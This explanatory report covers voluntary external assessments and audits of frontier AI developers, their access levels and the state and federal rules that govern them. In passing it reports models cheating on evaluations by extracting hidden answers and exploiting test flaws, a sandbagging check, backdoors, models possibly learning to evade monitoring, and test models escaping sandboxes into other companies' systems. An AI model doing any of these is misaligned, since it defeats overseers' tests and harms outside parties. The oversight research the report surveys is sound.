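# Voluntary external assessments of AI companies as a basis for safety governance

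## What is an external assessment of an AI company, and how is one carried out?

An external assessment of an AI company is an examination of its models, safeguards or safety practices by an organisation that the company does not own or run. It mostly concerns frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies test their own models before release to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. They publish many of the results, but everyone else largely has to take them on trust. The outside organisation, or assessor, provides a check by people who are not trying to launch a product.

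Some governments have begun to write rules for these assessments, but most so far have been voluntary, which means the developer can decline, narrow or end one without a legal penalty. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years until October 2024, told Fortune (2026) that no one forces the companies to work with outside experts, and that "they kind of write their own rules." The arrangements therefore differ between companies and sometimes between models. How far readers can rely on a favourable report depends a good deal on who made which decisions about the assessment.

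### Who the assessors are and what they examine

The best-known assessor outside government is METR, a non-profit funded by donations that measures how much AI models can do without human help. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. SecureBio tests their knowledge of virology, and Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests their skill at cyberattacks. Governments have their own assessors, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several assessors may test the same model. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and both government bodies, and that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidate.

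An assessor can also work without the developer's help, but can then assess only what is already available to the public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered publicly released models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Most assessments examine what a model can do and what it tends to do. Others examine the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A few examine how the company itself decides on releases, handles incidents or protects its models from theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated heavily on models and paid little attention to company practices or safety culture.

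Assessors sometimes review a company's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed equipment and expertise that few outsiders have, so the company ran them itself and asked assessors to criticise its methods and results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this "confirmation". It uses "robustness" when assessors apply their own methods, and "supplementation" when outside specialists help the company with its own tests. Supplementation may well improve those tests, but it is hardly an independent check on them.

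### One engagement from contract to response

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a convenient example, because METR wrote down the terms along with the findings.

An assessment begins with the developer's consent and a contract. Assessors who work with OpenAI sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. An assessor who wants to publish must first get OpenAI's written approval of the text. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR, for example, takes no compensation for its evaluations but accepts free access. The developer holds most of the power at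 this stage because it can choose the assessor, the subject and the date, although the assessor can bargain or refuse to sign.

Next, the developer decides what access to give the assessor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API, an interface for querying a model that stays on the company's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to hand over "only the minimum information necessary", which leaves the developer to judge what is necessary.

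The assessor must also keep information confidential. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. Assessors need to be particularly careful with versions that have weakened safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models at two of its testing partners had acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test.

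The assessor has the most freedom during the testing itself. METR ran its own set of software tasks, each rated by how long a human needs for it, to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This was hard to measure because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded the affected attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR made this judgement itself, but based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared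 by OpenAI, the company under assessment.

Assessors usually have little time, so they prepare in advance. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes writing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports, before the model arrives. The institute starts with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are surprising or worrying, it spends another one or two weeks on work that includes manual testing. If needed, specialists then spend several weeks trying to break the safeguards.

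The assessor then drafts its findings and may share an early version with the developer. For GPT-5, METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025 and published its evaluation on 7 August. The developer also reviews the text before publication. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the exercise for robust formal oversight.

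According to Sato, a METR staff member, the redactions in the GPT-5 report removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report. Sato adds that none of this affected the conclusions. The redactions were probably harmless, but readers cannot check the missing passages, so they have only METR's word for it.

Companies and assessors can also agree on other terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which no company had the right to approve the public report. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could drop out silently until it approved any of that information for the report.

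The developer summarises the findings in its system card, the document about testing and risks that accompanies a new model, and the assessor may publish a fuller report. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards do not name the assessors. Government institutes also withhold some results. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the AI Security Institute explains that it cannot release all its results because some of the material is sensitive. The institute also says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

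The developer decides what happens next. OpenAI's published contract excerpts don't give assessors any say over whether or when a model is released. A developer can choose to respond publicly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss when it recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the rest.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean anything from a week of typing questions into a model to months of studying its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, which are often all called "access".

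With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a user does. The developer can extend black-box access by showing the chain of thought, letting the assessor switch off the filters, or providing a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, the assessor can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, observe some of its internal activity, and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on data of the assessor's choosing. White-box access adds full access to the model's internal states and training signals, free choice of how to retrain it, and direct access to the filters. The developer can provide even white-box access through an API or on its own premises, so that the model's parameters never leave its servers.

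A company can give the assessor information about its training data, how it will deploy the model, its internal test results, and its safeguards. The level of detail also varies. For internal tests, the company may only assure the assessor that its results do not contradict the assessor's, or it may share full reports and transcripts.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. External assessors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week.

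Charnock and colleagues combine the three into Access Levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think suits minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days and AL3 requires more, so the week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short even for AL1. They think the companies could provide AL2 today. As far as they could tell, no external assessor had yet tried white-box access on a model whose developer keeps it closed. However, they had only public information, and some companies may grant more access than they announce.

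### Why shallow access misses dangers

A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of it, but a failure is much less conclusive because it can have several causes, which an assessor with shallow access often cannot tell apart. A false negative occurs when an assessment misses a dangerous ability.

A model may fail a capability test because it refused the task. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an assessor who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability, and users may find a way around the refusals after release. Assessors can avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse.

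A model may also score below its ability because the assessor gave it poor tools or too few tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated cyberattack run by the UK institute. Raising the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

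A third possibility is that the model noticed the test and did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for this by letting the model understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had no reason to doubt the reassuring result.

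Assessors can miss rare behaviour even when nothing else goes wrong. If a prompt draws a particular dangerous answer from a model once in 10,000 tries, an assessor who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). With grey-box access, the assessor can calculate how likely that answer is from the probabilities of its successive words, without waiting for it to appear. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off, are even harder to find, because an assessor who doesn't know the trigger could query the model for a very long time without hitting on it. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questions and answers missed entirely. That evidence comes from openly available models, so applying it to closed ones is an inference, though a reasonable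 one.

In three weeks or less, assessors can usually run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

Shallow access can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. When human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

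Testing a finished model cannot answer some questions. OpenAI's own monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, and METR took that as a good sign about the monitoring. But METR worried that if later models misbehave less, it would be unclear whether they had improved or had learned in training to avoid getting caught. METR considers this impossible to settle with ordinary testing before release, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

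### How much confidence an assessment supports

Brundage and colleagues want assessment to move towards covering the company as a whole. They use the term "frontier AI auditing" for a rigorous outside check that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and measures its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. The group includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, who might well carry out such audits, so it has some stake in the demand for them.

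They look beyond a single model because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. A company whose public product behaves well may also have an internal model with broader permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit, so that the system in use is no longer the one the auditor saw.

Audits differ in how much of this they can rule out, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

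| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and removable filters; some internal information; talks with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
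| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documentation, decision records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
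| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computer use; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence, gathered by repeating a sample of the company's internal tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. An AAL-3 conclusion is highly likely to be true, but a reader who expects the company to exploit any opening would still hesitate to rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that reader, and Brundage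 and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

They say current audits reach AAL-1 at most. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first to reach that level. Sabotage risk is the danger that the company's own models might work against it. They concede that some other industries would not accept work at this level as an audit.

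They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

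## Which external assessments does the law require, and which are voluntary?

As of December 2026, most external assessment of frontier AI developers is still voluntary in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The clearest exception is Illinois, which will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. An EU code calls for outside evaluation, but developers don't have to sign it. The US federal government describes its testing of new models as voluntary, although in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

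A law can require an external assessment, require the developer to disclose whether one took place, or punish false statements about one. The last two are easy to overestimate because they leave the assessment itself voluntary. A developer whose models have never been assessed by an outsider can comply with a disclosure rule by reporting that, and a ban on false statements doesn't apply if the developer makes no statement.

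### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement only to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A model trained with less computation falls outside the Act, however capable it is. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days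 after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

From then on, the company must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises or take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

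The company may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. This right is narrower than the one OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is still broad, because a company could argue that much of its safety work is a trade secret.

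The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous, so an auditor could correctly find that it had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, whereas voluntary assessors currently mostly test models and do little checking of whether companies follow their frameworks.

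The framework must also describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum for their use, so outside testing of models remains voluntary even in Illinois. However, the report that accompanies each new frontier model must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban would presumably apply to a company that falsely announced that outside experts had found its model safe.

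Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and skipping the audit counts as a violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so a company that skipped the audit in its first year might pay no more than one that complied. I don't expect the fine to deter companies of this size much, though the publicity might.

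The audit duty could also change before it starts. A developer may instead follow a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. One condition is that the law or document requires comparable third-party audits. Congress might also override the Act. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

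### California and New York: disclosure

Illinois took much of the text of SB 315 from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither of those laws requires annual third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says they generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports. These documents can tell outsiders a lot about a company, but readers have to rely on the company's own account, as they do with a system card.

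Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. This is convincing for disclosure, but only Illinois requires an audit, although anyone in the country will be able to read the published reports.

### The European Union: a code that developers can decline to sign

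The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice to help companies comply in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess these models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists two exceptions. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception could apply often if there are too few qualified evaluators.

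The evaluators are also supposed to get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. That would be much deeper access than most assessors get today. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, so a signatory has some room to decide for itself.

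The whole Code is optional, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a "voluntary tool". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by the Act, but it can try to persuade the Commission that its internal testing is good enough. Cooley groups the relevant parts of the Act with California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

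Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, demand access to a model, or order a recall, whether or not the developer signed the Code. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a later date of August 2027. The Commission can therefore require an outside examination of a particular model, but this is a power to investigate, and a developer could release many models without the Commission ever using it.

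### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK relies on agreements between developers and its AI Security Institute, which needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before release. Such agreements can lead to extensive testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that before the launch of its Fable 5 model, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

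### The US federal framework

Federal testing also began with agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

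On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

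A president probably could not have created such a requirement by order alone. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the administration would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a developer could take part in everything it offers without any outsider checking whether its model helps with biological weapons or tries to escape human control.

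The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government was inviting companies to take part, not compelling them. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the starting date. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. But around the start of November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

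The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to build public trust. If people don't know who evaluated the model, by what criteria or with what result, they have to trust the White House as well as the company. They may also suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and political revenge when it blocks one. Cato accepts that the government should classify details that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. It also asks whether a company that won government approval despite making a false safety claim would remain liable for any resulting damage.

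The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no one outside the agency is responsible for catching errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's work. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money, so the proposal would answer part of Cato's complaint without publishing anything an attacker could use.

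### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models already on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter forbade access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone.

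The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code, and earlier export rules did not treat mere potential access to a technology as a release of it. The department might reply that rivals can obtain some of the technology by training their own models on large numbers of Fable's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

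Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that had revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

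On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported that Fable was back worldwide the next day.

### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Anthropic's were still restricted. At the government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

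The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the testing is voluntary in name only. It argues that the administration's steps together let the president determine the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public gets them, even though no single step created a licensing regime. OpenAI may have agreed to the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank that often opposes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion about the testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) regarded the events of June as proof of the involuntary approval regime it had predicted when Trump signed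 the order.

The government, by contrast, presents the framework as an invitation and the export controls as a separate national security measure. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the risk that the models might be diverted to people who should not have them. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that it had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

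I think the critics are right about June and early July. Two leading developers needed the government's consent to offer their best models widely. The German broadcaster DW, citing Lutnick's letter, reports that the controls on Anthropic's models ended after the company agreed to conditions, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks, and these look a lot like licence terms. It is harder to say whether this has become a standing system, because one case involved a legal order and the other a request, and the rules for later models are secret.

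Even if it is licensing, it falls well short of a mandate for external assessment. The public learns almost nothing from it, and no statute specifies what a company must submit to or when it has passed. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic was still ordered to withdraw the model.

### What is compulsory where

| Place | What the law requires | What remains voluntary |
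|---|---|---|
| Illinois | From 2028, a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance; disclosure of outside evaluators' role; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Outside testing of models |
| California and New York | Developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them | Third-party audits |
| European Union | Compliance with the AI Act; access to models if the Commission demands it (since August 2026 for new models) | Signing the Code, with its external evaluations |
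| United Kingdom | No general duty to undergo external assessment | Testing by the AI Security Institute |
| US federal government | No general duty to undergo external assessment; export controls can restrict a model, on an uncertain legal basis | Cyber testing before release, at least on paper |

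## Do the benefits of outside assessment outweigh its costs in secrecy, security and staff time?

The law requires few external assessments, so most happen only because a developer has agreed to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for agreeing. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The paper argues that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and much of its reasoning also applies to ordinary testing over the internet. The argument is fairly strong for society as a whole but weaker for the company, which bears most of the costs and gets only some of the benefits. Nobody has yet measured these costs or benefits.

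### What outsiders can add

Developers test their own models, usually with better access than any outsider gets, so an assessor has to contribute something they lack, most obviously independence. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots.

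*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics, argues that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, that their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's staff, and that they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. But this describes people who work without a contract, and the report puts contractors in a separate category. No company will show an unreleased model to thousands of people. The assessors who do see one have mostly signed nondisclosure agreements, and some need the company's approval to publish. They are more independent than employees, but only part of the report's argument applies to them.

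Assessors may also know things that the company doesn't. A government institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and a specialist in virology may notice that a company has set its danger threshold in the wrong place. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues add that a well-resourced assessor can correct false alarms. A developer that wrongly believes its model is dangerous may delay or restrict it needlessly, so correcting the mistake benefits the company directly.

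The public cannot check some claims at all, such as the claim that the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer has some incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Giving every version an arbitrary identifier, as they suggest, would be an easy improvement that lets outsiders match the version on sale to the one tested without learning anything about how the model works.

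The most important benefit is probably finding faults before they hurt anyone. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it "temporarily slowed model development" and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. Outside assessors might have found the weaknesses behind these incidents first. In a short pilot in March, METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. This is good evidence that assessors can find what staff have missed, but we can't tell from it whether any of those weaknesses would have led to an incident, or whether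 METR would have found the ones that did.

After an incident, assessors who already know the company can start work sooner because they have signed the contracts, obtained the permissions and learned where the records are. A new investigator has to do all this while the company is trying to contain the damage.

Finally, a company can show the results to other people. Bommasani and colleagues think that public standards with outside verification could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, and could start a "race to the top" because rivals' shortcuts would become visible. Business customers could use the results to choose a supplier. Insurers could use them to estimate how likely a loss is, since there is little history of AI accidents to go on. A thin assessment wouldn't help an insurer much, however, because learning that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular ability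 would tell them very little about how often a company's safeguards will fail.

### Trade secrets

An assessor who understands how a model works may also understand how to build a better one. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that learned a year's worth of improvements it had missed could match its old results with roughly a third of the computation. The value of this knowledge helps explain why developers stopped publishing details of their models' architecture.

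Some valuable knowledge isn't written down. Charnock and colleagues call it tacit knowledge, and their examples include how engineers approach security problems and how they get better performance out of AI agents. An embedded assessor picks it up from corridor talk and informal conversations, in which employees may say more than they would put in a document. The assessor may not realise which remarks were valuable.

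Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company can limit assessors to the systems that comparable staff use, log their activity, and keep them away from unrelated work. It can also supply their computers and screen any notes before they leave the building. In American patent cases, lawyers already inspect the other side's source code on that side's own secured machines and cannot take copies away. Because assessors will remember some of what they learn, Charnock and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before an assessor may join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States already have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

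These measures protect documents fairly well but do less about what assessors remember. A cooling-off period can stop an assessor from taking a job at a rival, but not from examining that rival, as assessors ordinarily do. METR, for example, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Charnock and colleagues reply that employees may be free to move straight to a competitor, so a tightly restricted assessor could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee. That comparison seems right, but the company has to employ its engineers anyway, so an assessor adds to the risk they already pose.

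The protections also weaken the assessment. Assessors who never overhear anything can't learn of safety problems that way. Redaction is an even greater loss for the public, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but, as with the redacted GPT-5 report, they have to trust METR about the rest.

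### Stolen credentials and exposed models

Trade secrets can leak through an honest assessor. A thief or a foreign intelligence service can also get in through the access the company gave the assessor. The worst case is the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back.

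Hurel and colleagues mapped these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix, which pairs types of access with types of harm. They rate a pair "high" if the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, "medium" if the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where they saw no relevant link.

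| What the assessor can do or see | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
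| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could use it to remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. But every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only ask the model questions might train a rival model on the answers. An assessor's results are also sensitive, since a list of the ways a model's safeguards fail would help anyone trying to get around them.

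The ratings are a helpful checklist, but a company can't work out its expected losses from them. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and based them on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. The project, which Google supported, involved 39 experts in all. The ratings also don't show how much risk an assessment adds. Asking a model questions is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer of a released model can already do this. An assessment adds risk when the assessor has something that customers don't, such as an unreleased model or a version without refusals.

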